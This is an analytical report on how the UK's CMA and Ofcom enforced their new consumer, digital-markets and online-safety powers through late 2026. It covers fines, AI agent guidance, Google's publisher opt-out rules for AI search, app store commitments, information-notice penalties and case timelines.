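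The fines are small compared with the legal maximum of 10% of turnover. The AA's was about 0.3% of its group's turnover. The law firm Bristows, in *CMA fines Marks Electrical over consumer breach as bigger penalties loom*, calls the penalties in that case "relatively modest". Another firm, Geldards, argues in *The CMA means business* that the early fines should not be seen as an upper limit.

The CMA had warned that early fines would probably be lower because it could punish only a short part of each breach. This explains only part of the gap. The AA's breach lasted about eight months, and even a fine three times as large would have been under 1% of turnover. The CMA's other reasons for reducing the fine will also apply to many later cases. Large companies often break the law in only one part of their business, and many will co-operate and give refunds once caught.

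A better test is whether breaking the law could still be profitable. If a company's gain equals the money it later has to refund, Marks Electrical's fine and refunds together came to 2.2 times its gain. A company facing the same terms would expect to lose money only if its chance of getting caught was above about 45%. That threshold is about 40% for StubHub and 15% for the AA. The real chance must have been much lower, since the CMA has investigated 23 businesses and nearly half of all online businesses used dripped fees in 2023.

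This calculation leaves out legal costs, bad publicity and the larger fine a repeat offender might face. It also overstates Marks Electrical's gain, because the company had to provide the services it charged for. But it doesn't count any extra sales that a misleadingly low price brings in. The fines so far don't show that breaking the law is unprofitable for a company that expects to settle, although Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, said when announcing the AA's fine that under the new powers "it will never pay to break the law".

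The CMA's letters may change behaviour more than its fines do. The CMA says many of the businesses it wrote to in November 2025 quickly stopped adding extras by default, but it hasn't said how many. Repeating the 2023 research would show whether drip pricing has become less common.

### First steps on AI products

The CMA has also begun applying consumer law to AI. In 2026 it published guidance on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The CMA explained that existing consumer law applies to these agents as it does to any other product or service.

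In July the CMA opened an investigation into how Microsoft told customers about changes to Microsoft 365 Personal and Family subscriptions. The changes included new AI features such as the assistant Copilot. The CMA is examining whether customers got the right information about what they were paying for, not whether Copilot works well or is safe, so it could have brought much the same case if Microsoft had added extra storage instead.

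Meta told the CMA about its plans for Muse, its personal AI agent, several weeks before launching it in the UK on 24 November 2026. After discussions with the CMA, Meta changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer to consumers, but the CMA (2026) did not say which terms had changed. It said the talks were continuing and that it would closely review how Muse worked in practice.

The CMA expects a company that offers such an agent to explain its risks and limits when people sign up and while they use it. Users should be able to easily control what the agent can access and how much it can do without asking. The agent must work as advertised, and the terms must not contain surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong.

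The CMA can check Meta's terms by reading them, much as it checked the AA's booking pages. But to find out whether Muse respects a user's settings, it would have to test the agent on many different tasks or get records from Meta. It would have to do this after launch, because consumer law doesn't require a company to get the CMA's approval before releasing a product.

The CMA has set up an online form where people can report problems with AI agents. That should help it find failures that users notice, such as a purchase they never approved. But users might never know that their agent could have found a better deal, and so might not report it.

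## How has the CMA used its powers over the largest technology firms?

By early December 2026 the CMA had used the digital markets part of the DMCC Act to impose three conduct requirements (binding rules for a single firm), all on Google's search business. It doesn't appear to have found any breaches of these requirements or issued any fines for them. The most detailed of the three, on publishers' content in AI search features, came into force only on 3 December.

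### Designating a firm

The CMA has nine months from opening an investigation to decide whether to designate a firm as having strategic market status, according to Macfarlanes' *Getting down to business*. A designation lasts five years. It doesn't imply that the firm did anything wrong, and it doesn't restrict the firm's conduct until the CMA adds a rule.

| Firm | Activity | Case opened | Legal deadline | Result |
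|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Search and search advertising | 14 Jan 2025 | 13 Oct 2025 | Designated 10 Oct 2025 |
| Apple | Mobile platform (operating systems, app store, browser) | 23 Jan 2025 | 22 Oct 2025 | Designated 22 Oct 2025 |
| Google | Mobile platform | 23 Jan 2025 | 22 Oct 2025 | Designated 22 Oct 2025 |
| Microsoft | Business software | 14 May 2026 | 13 Feb 2027 | Designation proposed 16 Oct 2026 |

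These dates come from the CMA's case pages, including the CMA's *Apple’s mobile platform* and the CMA's *Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026).

The second stage has no such deadline. The CMA can impose a conduct requirement at any point after designation, according to its publication *Google's general search and search advertising services*. It must first consult the public and show that the requirement is proportionate. The requirement must also serve at least one of three aims (fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency) and be of a type the Act permits. If the CMA later investigates a suspected breach, the Act gives it six months to reach a finding.

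The CMA finished the search case three days before the deadline and both mobile cases on the last day. Progress has varied where there is no deadline. The first conduct requirement for Google search came almost eight months after designation, while Apple still had none after more than 13 months.

Cloud computing is missing from the table. In 2025 a CMA market investigation found that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power in cloud services and recommended designation cases, according to Slaughter and May's *Cloud “remains central” to CMA’s approach*. On 31 March 2026 the CMA's board decided not to prioritise those cases and announced the case on Microsoft's business software instead. Macfarlanes predicted in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* that people would ask whether the CMA was under-using its new powers.

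In cloud services, the CMA is relying on changes that Amazon and Microsoft announced in March. By October it thought more could be done to improve customers' choice, according to the CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026). On 19 November it began asking cloud developers for evidence on the tools that control who can access a system and on Kubernetes, which manages software across many servers. If either company abandoned its changes, the CMA would have to designate that company in cloud services before it could impose a rule.

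### The seven requirements proposed so far

The CMA has proposed seven conduct requirements and imposed three of them.

| Requirement | Main content | Proposed | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google search: publishers | Let publishers keep their content out of Google's AI | 28 Jan 2026 | Imposed 3 June |
| Google search: fair ranking | Rank results by objective, non-discriminatory criteria and give notice of major changes | 28 Jan 2026 | Imposed 17 June |
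| Google search: data portability | Let users transfer their search data to other services | 28 Jan 2026 | Imposed 17 June |
| Google search: user choice | Offer screens on which users pick a search engine | 28 Jan 2026 | Apparently still a proposal |
| Google mobile: steering | Let apps send users elsewhere to pay | 30 June 2026 | Proposal |
| Apple mobile: steering | Let apps send users elsewhere to pay | 30 June 2026 | Proposal |
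| Apple mobile: contactless access | Let other firms use the iPhone's NFC chip, which handles contactless payments | 20 Oct 2026 | Proposal |

The data portability rule probably changed little at first, because Google already offered the tool voluntarily. But Google can no longer withdraw the tool in the UK without breaking a binding rule.

The CMA's *Fair ranking CR notice* gives publishers a way to alert the CMA to a problem. If at least 50 publishers give Google feedback on a major ranking change within 30 business days, Google must send the CMA the details. Google must also offer a way to settle disputes with publishers it has manually removed from its search index.

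KGI (2026), a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, told the CMA that its search proposals would do little for rival search engines, which would still lack distribution, important data and search results they could license. The CMA had considered some further measures but was waiting to see how cases in the United States and the EU turned out.

The steering rules would affect revenue more directly. Apple and Google restrict developers from sending users outside an app to pay, which would avoid the usual app store commission. Under the CMA's proposal, the two companies could charge a fee on these outside purchases, but it would have to be fair and lower than their current commissions (Stanciuc, *UK regulator proposes letting developers steer users off Apple and Google payments*, 2026). Apple called the plan "highly intrusive" and said it amounted to price regulation (iClarified,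 *Apple Tells UK Regulator App Store Proposals Constitute Price Regulation*, 2026).

Without a cap on its fee, Apple could permit outside payments and then charge so much for them that no developer would use them, though Apple has a point that a cap is a form of price control. Customers may not pay less either way. In *UK CMA Proposals for External Payments and NFC*, a collection of commentary by Tsai (2026), John Gruber supported steering but doubted that it would necessarily lower prices. Nick Heer replied that it would be no bad thing for an independent developer to keep more of the same price.

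### What publishers can now refuse

Google's crawler reads web pages so that they can appear in search results. Google also uses those pages in AI Overviews, which are AI-written answers within the results, and in AI Mode, a more conversational kind of search. More than 90% of UK searches are made on Google, so few publishers could realistically block the crawler altogether. The CMA concluded that publishers had too little choice over how Google used their pages in these AI features.

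The rule protects anyone who puts content on the web, so it covers a shop or a blogger as well as a newspaper. They can refuse two uses of their pages:

- **Training**, in which Google uses the pages to develop an AI model. This includes fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model.
- **Grounding**, in which the AI draws on the pages to write or check a particular answer.

Both refusals apply in Google's search engine and in its other AI products, such as the Gemini assistant. For grounding in search, Google must let publishers withdraw individual directories of their sites and, from 3 March 2027, single pages. A newspaper could then keep its recipes in AI Overviews and withhold its investigations.

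The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* prohibits Google from punishing a publisher for refusing, for example by ranking its pages lower in ordinary search results. It also prohibits Google from bypassing the refusal by acquiring the same pages from someone else.

The CMA's final decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), sets out limits on the right to refuse. Google doesn't have to remove pages that it added to a model before the publisher refused. It can still use open-source datasets, even if they contain pages the publisher has withheld. Google also doesn't have to offer separate choices for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Several publishers had wanted them because AI Overviews are so prominent that a publisher might feel obliged to stay in them, and would then have to accept AI Mode too. The CMA thought more controls would make the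 system too complicated.

The rule covers AI output shown to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is based. But Google decided to offer its new controls worldwide, according to *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026).

### What Google has to show publishers

Google must tell publishers how often their content appears in its AI search features and how often users click on it, so that publishers know what they would lose by refusing. It can combine the figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google must also label visits that come from AI features, so that publishers can use their own data to see whether those readers stay, subscribe or buy anything.

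Google must publish an explanation of how it uses publishers' content and what each control does. It can leave out commercial information if disclosure might significantly harm its legitimate business interests, but must tell the CMA when it does. In its AI answers, it must take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately and give users a way to reach them.

After the consultation, the CMA tightened some parts of the rule and loosened others. Publishers won control over fine-tuning, and the CMA moved page-level control from its guidance into the binding text and added the ban on retaliation. Google persuaded the CMA to drop a list of the products covered and a proposal to publish figures on how accurate Google's AI answers are. The CMA accepted that publishing these figures for Google alone could put the company at a disadvantage, and it had seen no evidence that Google was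 less accurate than comparable services.

### How the CMA checks compliance

Google must appoint a nominated officer to monitor its compliance and report to the CMA. The CMA also expected a written compliance plan within a month of imposing the rule. The first report covers 3 June to 3 December 2026 and is due on 3 January 2027. The second is due in July 2027, and later ones will be annual if the CMA is generally satisfied.

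The CMA's *Notice under section 84(3) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* sets out what each report must contain. Google must explain how each control works, how the control was tested and how many publishers used it. It must also describe any audits, supply relevant internal documents and say what it did to avoid bypassing publishers' choices. The nominated officer must declare that they took reasonable steps to ensure the report is complete and accurate. The CMA expects to require Google to publish a summary or a non-confidential version.

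Outsiders can easily check some of this. A publisher that has withdrawn a page can search for the subject and see whether Google's AI still cites the page, but it can't see whether Google used the page to train a model. To check that, the CMA depends mainly on Google's own account and documents, unless it uses its formal powers to demand more.

The Financial Times, the internet company Cloudflare and several others wanted an independent audit at the start. Google said an audit would be inefficient and disproportionate, and that its internal processes should be enough. The CMA decided against the audit because it would have Google's compliance plan and regular reports. It can still commission an expert's report if it becomes concerned.

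Many respondents also wanted Google to run separate crawlers for search and AI, so that they could block the AI one themselves. The CMA considered this about as effective as the controls it chose, but less proportionate. It said Google could still pass pages between its internal systems, so someone would have to monitor those systems either way. That seems right, but it is also a good argument for the independent audit the CMA turned down. Without one, the CMA has to judge Google's later reports against a starting position that no outsider has checked.

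### Whether publishers will use the controls

Google began to offer an AI search opt-out in June, but publishers could not yet get the click data they needed to judge it (Southern, 2026, *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out, But Not The Data*). In November the Daily Mail was among the publishers still waiting for that data (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out*). If the first compliance report shows that few publishers opted out, the CMA won't be able to tell from that number alone whether the rest were content or were waiting for the data.

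Some publishers may also have agreed not to opt out. In July, Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*, reported that new deals with Google prevented publishers from opting out of AI indexing. The CMA treats deals between Google and publishers as a possible sign of success, since they could show that Google has more reason to pay for content. But the rule also forbids Google to "seek to prevent" publishers from using the controls. If a deal still had such a term after 3 December, the CMA would have to decide whether the term was a fair exchange for payment or a breach, which could become one of its first enforcement questions.

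The rule doesn't make Google pay for anything. In January 2026 the CMA planned to wait 12 months to see the effect of its first measures before deciding whether to act on payment terms. By June, after Google had announced that it would build AI further into search, the CMA was prepared to bring that work forward if needed.

### The app store commitments

The CMA accepted commitments from Apple and Google to address most of its concerns about how they run their app stores, instead of imposing requirements. It published the companies' proposals on 10 February 2026, and the final versions took effect on 1 April.

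Both companies promised to review and rank apps fairly, objectively and transparently. They agreed to explain why they reject an app, to let developers appeal, and to safeguard the data they collect from developers. In its *Commitments Concerning App Certainty and Developer Requests for Interoperability* (2026), Apple also promised a clearer process for developers who want their apps to work with more of the iPhone's features.

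These commitments are not legally binding. The DMCC Act provides for binding commitments, which the CMA can enforce with fines, but the law firm Kennedys notes in *The UK digital markets regime in action* that these were made outside that procedure. If Apple broke them, the CMA couldn't fine it, and developers couldn't sue under the Act as they could if Apple broke a conduct requirement.

The CMA says it "will not hesitate" to move to formal requirements if the commitments fail. It would then have to propose a rule, consult on it and give the company time to comply. The publisher rule came into force just over 10 months after the CMA proposed it. On that timetable, a company that broke its commitments in January could avoid a binding rule until November, and the CMA could fine it only for what it did after that.

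Most respondents to the CMA's call for evidence opposed the commitments. Computer Weekly (2026) quoted one critic who said the commitments "largely codify what the companies already say they do". The same critic objected that the CMA had put off steering, the issue that most affects prices. The CMA published its steering proposals by the end of June, as planned, but had not imposed them by early December.

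The CMA replied that commitments were the "swiftest and most pragmatic" way to deal with these particular concerns and freed staff for other work. The app store commitments did take effect sooner, a little over five months after designation, compared with nearly 14 months for the publisher rule. But the commitments mostly concern procedure and Apple and Google had agreed to them, so they were bound to take less time than a rule that Google contested.

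A better test is whether developers now get faster reviews and clearer reasons for rejections. The CMA is monitoring this but doesn't seem to have published any results. If the results are poor, the CMA will find it hard to defend its decision to accept promises that most respondents opposed.

### Political pressure on the CMA

In January 2025, ministers replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business, on an interim basis. The change came a week after the CMA opened its Google search case and two days before it opened the mobile cases. Ministers wanted regulators to do more for economic growth, and in May 2025 the government set this out in a strategic steer, a formal statement of its priorities for the CMA. The steer also asks the CMA to avoid duplicating effective action by regulators abroad.

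The United States also applied pressure. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies. Every firm the CMA has designated is American, as is Microsoft.

The CMA's own documents show that the steer affects its choices. *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026) names the steer, alongside the CMA's prioritisation principles, as a guide to future decisions. The CMA also wanted to assess American and European action against Google before deciding on some further measures.

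But the growth instruction can also give the CMA a reason to act, because a rule that costs Apple money might help British companies grow. The CMA justifies its steering proposals partly by their value to UK app developers, especially in gaming, and its work on contactless access by the strength of the UK's financial technology firms.

The inference that the new chair or the tariff threats changed any particular decision is much weaker. The best evidence for it is that the CMA passed over the cloud cases its own inquiry had recommended and accepted app store promises that most respondents opposed. The CMA said it accepted the promises for reasons of speed and staffing. It has gone ahead with three binding rules for Google and a proposal to designate Microsoft, which is hard to explain if American pressure was decisive. A regulator with too few staff to pursue everything at once might have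 made the same choices without pressure from Washington.

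## What happens when a company ignores a demand for information?

In the drip-pricing and age-check cases, the CMA and Ofcom could see the breaches on the companies' websites. A regulator enforcing frontier AI testing rules would have to ask the developer which tests it ran and what the model did, so the penalty for not answering would matter more than it has in most cases so far.

### What a notice can demand

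Ofcom can demand any information it needs for its online safety work, provided the demand is proportionate. Ofcom's *Provisional Decision* (2025) on 4chan shows that it sent the company two notices, one about its risk assessment and one about its revenue. 4chan had 15 days to answer each notice, and if it didn't hold the information, it had to explain why.

Deadlines vary with the request. Ofcom gave 30 days to the file-sharing service Im.ge, and the CMA gave 41 days to the parking company Euro Car Parks. Ofcom can serve a notice by email, and the notice is legally presumed to have been served 48 hours after it is sent.

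Ofcom expects answers to be accurate, complete and on time, so a company that replies can still be fined. Ofcom fined Itai Tech £5,000 for supplying information late. In an older telecoms case, Ofcom's *Confirmation Decision under section 139A* fined Virgin Media £25,000 for an incomplete answer, when the company's annual revenue was almost £5 billion. Ofcom blamed the omission on carelessness and poor systems.

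Wrong answers are harder for a regulator to spot because it needs something to check them against. Ofcom's *Investigation into Fenix International Limited (Fenix)’s compliance with its duty* (2025) led to a penalty for the company behind OnlyFans over inaccurate answers. Meta received a £450,000 fine in November 2026 for the same kind of failure. Both cases came under older legislation.

Ofcom also warns that failing to comply with a notice can be a criminal offence.

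### Seven attempts to reach Euro Car Parks

The CMA imposed the first fine under its new powers on Euro Car Parks, a family-owned company that runs car parks for other businesses (CMA press release, December 2025 decision). The CMA wanted information to help it decide whether to open an investigation into the company.

On 25 July 2025 the CMA sent its notice to the company's registered office by tracked post, and a member of staff delivered another copy by hand. The CMA's *Final enforcement notice to Euro Car Parks Limited for failure to comply* lists five more attempts over the next six weeks or so:

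- emails on 4 August
- emails to a wider set of addresses on 20 August
- a letter delivered by hand on 5 September, the day after the deadline
- the same letter by post on 8 September
- a secure email on 8 September, which none of the recipients had logged in to read a month later

Euro Car Parks didn't reply to any of them. When the CMA delivered the letter on 5 September, an employee said staff had already passed the notice to the director it was addressed to.

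On 20 October the CMA issued a provisional notice proposing a fine of £473,000, plus £11,000 for each further day the company did not answer. This time an officer of the company immediately checked that the document was genuine, partly because it contained the word "enforcement". The first information arrived two weeks later. The company finished answering on 4 December, three months after the original deadline.

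Euro Car Parks said it had taken the CMA's emails for a scam. Its officers were suspicious of the urgent language, an exclamation mark, the request for a director's email address and a CMA employee signing off with "many thanks" and a first name. They blocked the CMA's email addresses. The company also said the director named on the notice was abroad when it arrived and no longer ran the business day to day.

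A company can avoid a fine if it had a reasonable excuse, such as an unforeseeable event beyond its control. The CMA decided that Euro Car Parks didn't have one. The CMA's emails had come from official government addresses, it had delivered papers by hand, and it had asked for information rather than money. Nobody at the company had phoned to check. The CMA called the company's conduct reckless, though it didn't find that the company had meant to obstruct it.

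The calculation was much simpler than the AA's. The legal maximum for the fixed fine was 1% of the £63.1 million turnover of Euro Car Parks' parent company, or about £631,000. The CMA took 75% of that because the breach was serious and the company was highly culpable, and rounded it to £473,000. The fine was about 17 days of Euro Car Parks' average profit. The company got no discount for co-operating late, but the CMA dropped the daily penalty.

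### The fight over the company's name

After the final decision on 10 December, Euro Car Parks tried to stop the CMA from naming it. It first used the CMA's complaints procedure, and the CMA delayed publication while it considered the complaint. When the complaint failed, Euro Car Parks asked the High Court for an injunction that would have allowed the CMA to publish only a version of the decision that didn't identify the company.

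The managing director, Rita Tucker, told the court that press coverage had led to threats against the family and abuse of staff, and that she feared this would happen again. Mrs Justice Eady (2026), in *Euro Car Parks Limited v Competition & Markets Authority*, accepted that these fears were genuine. But the company had supplied no evidence, even after the CMA pointed this out, and the judge didn't find it credible that this kind of penalty would lead to physical attacks.

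The judge refused the injunction on 11 February 2026. Naming companies helps deter others from ignoring notices, and a decision about an unnamed parking operator would have cast suspicion on its competitors. The judge said the public would have a right to know about the decision even if Euro Car Parks won its appeal against the fine. The CMA published the decision two days later.

The company's efforts delayed publication by about two months. They suggest that it was at least as worried about being named as about the fine. Publicity is a less useful threat against a company like 4chan, which has publicly mocked Ofcom's fines.

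### The appeal and the later investigation

Euro Car Parks appealed to the High Court on 6 January 2026, the last day of the 28-day appeal period and the day before the fine was due. It argues that the CMA got the facts and the law wrong and acted unreasonably. The CMA's *Euro Car Parks Ltd fixed penalty* (2026) confirms that the company doesn't have to pay until the appeal ends, unless the court orders otherwise.

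The appeal was still going on in mid-July, according to Lewis Silkin's *No Parking* (2026), and no outcome appears to have been published since. The fine may therefore still be unpaid a year after the CMA imposed it, even though Euro Car Parks is a British business that the CMA can easily find, unlike most of the companies Ofcom has fined.

On 15 July 2026, nearly a year after sending the first notice, the CMA opened a consumer investigation into Euro Car Parks. According to the CMA's *Euro Car Parks* (2026), the investigation covers parking charges for drivers who were queuing for petrol pumps or using services such as car washes, and how the company handles appeals. The CMA expects to gather information until spring 2027 and has made no finding. It has also written to other parking operators about similar concerns.

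The provisional notice got the CMA its answers, but the CMA says the delay held up its work for nearly two months. If the company was treating drivers unfairly, it could keep doing so in the meantime.

Most companies seem to answer the CMA. It sent 46 information notices in the first year of the new consumer regime, and Euro Car Parks was the only company it fined for not answering one. That doesn't show how complete the other answers were.

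### Im.ge and Ofcom's smaller fines

Im.ge's provider held out much longer. On 1 April 2025 Ofcom asked the provider for a copy of its risk assessment and an explanation of how it found and removed known child sexual abuse images. The provider missed the 1 May deadline, and Ofcom opened an investigation on 10 June. The provider then ignored a second notice, about its revenue.

On 17 December Ofcom fined the provider £20,000 for both failures, ordered it to answer, and added a daily penalty of £100 for up to 60 days. The risk assessment the provider eventually sent was dated 3 March 2026, more than two weeks after the daily penalty would have reached its limit. Ofcom's provisional decision in February on the risk assessment itself probably did more to get a response than the daily penalty.

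Ofcom's proposal to treat Im.ge as high risk even though the company did not respond is a useful way to deal with this problem. But it relies on what child protection organisations had already found on the site, and it would be harder to justify for a service that outsiders knew little about.

The table compares Im.ge's fine with five others and with Ofcom's £18 million ceiling.

| Provider | Fixed fine for not answering | Share of £18 million | Fixed fines for other breaches | Silence fine as a share of the other fines |
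|---|---|---|---|---|
| Im.ge | £20,000 | 0.1% | None yet | – |
| 4chan | £20,000 | 0.1% | £520,000 | 4% |
| AVS | £50,000 | 0.3% | £1,000,000 | 5% |
| 8579 | £50,000 | 0.3% | £1,350,000 | 4% |
| Youngtek | £100,000 | 0.6% | £500,000 | 20% |
| Xgroovy (September 2026) | £30,000 | 0.2% | £700,000 | 4% |

Ofcom has also fined Itai Tech, Kick and Fapello for information failures. Its nine fixed fines for such failures total £335,000, less than the CMA's single fine on Euro Car Parks. Ofcom can impose much larger fines than the CMA, but this has made little difference so far because each Ofcom fine has been less than 1% of the maximum allowed, while the CMA's fine was 75% of its maximum.

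The size of the companies explains part of this. Under its rules, the CMA can fine a company with turnover below £3 million at most £30,000 for not answering, before any daily penalty. Three quarters of that is £22,500, close to what Ofcom fined Im.ge and 4chan. But size doesn't explain AVS's fine so well. Ofcom thought £1 million was proportionate for AVS's lack of age checks, so it presumably thought the company could afford more than £50,000 for ignoring a notice.

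Ofcom has warned that companies that miss important information deadlines "can expect to pay the price", but by October 2026 it had probably collected only £5,000 of the £335,000 in fines, all of it from Itai Tech.

### When silence pays

AVS's fines are a useful starting point for working out whether a company gains by staying silent. Not answering cost it £50,000 plus a daily penalty that reached £18,000, or £68,000 in total. Its underlying breach cost £1 million. For a company that pays its fines, silence is cheaper if:

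**cost of silence < reduction in the chance of the larger fine × size of the larger fine**

On AVS's figures, ignoring a demand for information saves money on average if it lowers the chance of the £1 million fine by more than 6.8 percentage points. It probably didn't do that for AVS, because Ofcom could see for itself that the sites had no effective age checks. If AVS had meant to pay its fines, ignoring the notice would only have added £68,000 to the total.

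Silence can be cheaper, however, when the evidence is inside the company. Suppose an honest answer would make the £1 million fine certain, while silence would leave the regulator with a 50% chance of proving its case. Silence would then cost the company £568,000 on average, £432,000 less than answering.

Ofcom treats a failure to engage as a reason for a higher fine. If silence raised the larger fine to £1.2 million in this example, the average cost of silence would be £668,000, still well below £1 million. Without that increase, the penalty for not answering would have to be at least £500,000 to remove the incentive to stay silent.

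Daily penalties could close the gap if they were large enough. The total would take more than four years to reach £500,000 at AVS's rate of £300 a day, assuming no time limit. It would take three days on the terms the CMA first proposed for Euro Car Parks. Euro Car Parks may be a larger business than AVS, but that can't account for all of the difference.

Ofcom's time limits on daily penalties further weaken the incentive to answer. 4chan's daily penalty for not answering began only after the final decision, 168 days after the first deadline, and stopped 60 days later. Ofcom considered the limit "appropriate and proportionate to the nature of the breach". Proportionality is a fair reason not to let a small company's debt grow forever, but the limit also reduces what a company pays for waiting.

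The problem is worse when companies don't pay their fines. If a company has the same small chance of having to pay either fine, the expected cost of each falls by the same proportion, so silence is cheaper in the same cases as before, but less money is at stake. A company that will never pay has no financial reason to spend any time on its answer.

An honest answer can also make a fine easier to collect, because it may reveal who owns the company, what else it runs and how much it earns. As an invented example, suppose AVS had a 10% chance of having to pay if it stayed silent and a 50% chance if it answered. It would pay about £107,000 on average by staying silent and £500,000 by answering, even if Ofcom was certain to prove the breach either way. A difference like this may help explain why companies whose breaches were easy to see still ignored Ofcom's notices.

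The calculation leaves out the threat of a court order blocking the site, the effect on reputation and the risk of prosecution. These matter most to companies with customers, staff or investors in the UK. Euro Car Parks, one such company, answered within weeks once it took the threat seriously.

### What regulators can do besides asking again

A regulator can sometimes get what it needs elsewhere. When 4chan didn't respond, Ofcom emailed the company's registered agent in Delaware, which confirmed that it had passed the message on. Ofcom also looked for other evidence of how many UK users the site had. 4chan's advertising page implied about 1.4 million a month, while the analytics company Similarweb estimated between 265,000 and 360,000.

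Either figure was high enough to show that the Act applied, but one was four to five times the other, so outside evidence would have been a poor basis for anything that depended on the exact number.

Ofcom's powers to hold interviews, carry out inspections and commission expert reports are most useful when a company answers but Ofcom doubts the answer. An expert can check a written account against the system it describes, which would have been more informative than a third letter to a company like Meta. Ofcom can penalise a company that refuses to appoint an expert when told to, or that doesn't comply with an inspection. These powers would do little about a provider that Ofcom can't locate.

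None of the information cases described here appears to have involved an interview under these powers, an inspection or an expert's report. It's unclear whether Ofcom went ahead with the audits and remote inspections it was considering for Meta, TikTok and YouTube. The CMA decided against an early audit of Google's controls for publishers.

Personal liability also seems to be untested in these cases. Under the Online Safety Act, a senior manager can be prosecuted for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent some information offences, if the company has named them as responsible for its answer. That could make companies more likely to respond, since a manager may care more about a criminal record than about a fine the company can afford. But the company must first name a manager, and a company that ignores Ofcom won't do that.

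The CMA found that several senior managers at Euro Car Parks were involved in the breach, including the decision to block the CMA's emails, but it fined only the company.

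## How long do cases take, and why?

Ofcom's finished Online Safety Act cases took between four and 13 months from opening to a fine, with a median of about eight. The median was about nine months for the CMA's consumer cases and just under nine for its designations. These figures make both regulators look faster than they are, because many of the slowest cases are still open.

The table gives provisional dates where available. Most dates for the pornography cases come from Ofcom's log for its age-check programme. For the consumer cases, the final date is the day the CMA announced the outcome.

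| Case | Opened | Provisional decision | Final decision | Months from opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ofcom:** AVS | 30 July 2025 | 10 Oct 2025 | 3 Dec 2025 | 4.1 |
| Itai Tech | May 2025 | 17 Sept 2025 | Nov 2025 | About 6 |
| Kick | 30 July 2025 | 19 Nov 2025 | 11 Feb 2026 | 6.4 |
| 8579 | 30 July 2025 | 19 Nov 2025 | 20 Feb 2026 | 6.7 |
| Fapello | 19 Nov 2025 | 12 May 2026 | July 2026 | About 8 |
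| Youngtek | 10 Sept 2025 | 11 Feb 2026 | 26 May 2026 | 8.5 |
| 4chan | 10 June 2025 | – | 19 Mar 2026 | 9.3 |
| Xgroovy | 10 Sept 2025 | – | 4 Sept 2026 | 11.8 |
| Suicide forum | 9 Apr 2025 | – | 13 May 2026 | 13.1 |
| X | 12 Jan 2026 | None by 2 Dec 2026 | None yet | 10.6 so far |
| **CMA, consumer:** AA and BSM | 17 Nov 2025 | 6 Mar 2026 | 15 Apr 2026 | 4.9 |
| Marks Electrical | Nov 2025 | – | 18 June 2026 | About 7 |
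| StubHub UK | Nov 2025 | – | 23 June 2026 | About 7 |
| Gold's Gym, Wayfair, Appliances Direct | Nov 2025 | – | 14 Oct 2026 | About 11 |
| viagogo | Nov 2025 | 19 Nov 2026 | None yet | Over 12 so far |
| **CMA, designation:** Google search | 14 Jan 2025 | – | 10 Oct 2025 | 8.8 |
| Apple and Google mobile platforms | 23 Jan 2025 | – | 22 Oct 2025 | 8.9 |

First Time Videos is missing because Ofcom's log doesn't say when that case began. Im.ge is missing because its main case is unfinished.

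### Why the medians mislead

The medians include only finished cases, so they can understate how long a typical case takes. For example, Ofcom opened ten more pornography cases in September and November 2025, and by 6 October 2026 it had fined three of the providers (Youngtek, Fapello and Xgroovy), after a median of 8.5 months. All ten cases had started at least 10.5 months before that date, but only two had led to a fine within 10.5 months of opening. A typical case in this group therefore takes longer than 10.5 months to reach a fine, or never reaches one. Ofcom may have closed some of the other seven without a fine, though its log recorded no outcome for any of them by late May.

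The five cases from July 2025 went much faster than the ten that came later. Three ended in fines and two were closed, all within about eight months. One likely reason is that Ofcom could name the company in all five, but knew half of the later ten only by their websites. By the time of those later cases, it was also running more cases at once.

The CMA's consumer median has the same problem. Counting viagogo as the slowest of seven cases raises the median from about nine months to more than ten. Because all six finished cases ended in a settlement, nobody yet knows how long a CMA case takes when the company fights it.

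X's case has already lasted longer than seven of Ofcom's nine finished ones. Ofcom took 54 days to move from a provisional to a final decision on AVS, and 104 days on Youngtek. If it issued a provisional decision on X in early December and kept to that range, it would reach a final decision between late January and mid-March 2027, 12 to 14 months into the case. X has far more lawyers than either company, so the later date seems more realistic.

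### The wait before the first case

These durations leave out the time between Parliament passing each Act and the regulator opening its first case. The table counts months from the day each Act became law.

| Milestone | Online Safety Act | DMCC Act, consumer | DMCC Act, digital markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became law | 26 Oct 2023 | 24 May 2024 | 24 May 2024 |
| First main duties or powers in force | 17 Jan 2025 (15 months) | 6 Apr 2025 (10 months) | 1 Jan 2025 (7 months) |
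| First investigation | 9 Apr 2025 (17 months) | Nov 2025 (18 months) | 14 Jan 2025 (8 months) |
| First fine for not supplying information | 13 Oct 2025 (24 months) | 10 Dec 2025 (19 months) | None |
| First fine for breaking the main rules | Nov 2025 (25 months) | Apr 2026 (23 months) | None |

Ofcom and the CMA took almost equally long to fine a company for breaking the main rules, even though Ofcom had to build a new regime and the CMA was enforcing consumer rules it had worked with for years. The CMA's powers came into force sooner, but it then waited seven months before opening its first consumer cases.

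The CMA opened its first digital markets case, on Google search, within two weeks of getting the power to do so. Designating Google was only the first stage, and the publisher rule did not come into force until 3 December 2026, almost 23 months after the case opened and 30 months after the Act became law.

### What takes the time

Ofcom had to write its codes before most of the duties could start. Its chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs on 20 October 2026 that this had taken a year and a half (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026), which fits the roughly 17 months between the Act becoming law and the start of the illegal-content duties. He said Ofcom can't measure a company's response until it has a code to measure it against.

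The codes don't explain the delays that came afterwards. Ofcom opened its TikTok investigation almost a year after the children's safety duties began, and its Meta investigation about five months after Instants launched. It can open a case quickly when it wants to. It opened one into X a week after first contacting the company about Grok. The wait before the TikTok case opened was longer than most of the finished cases took from start to fine.

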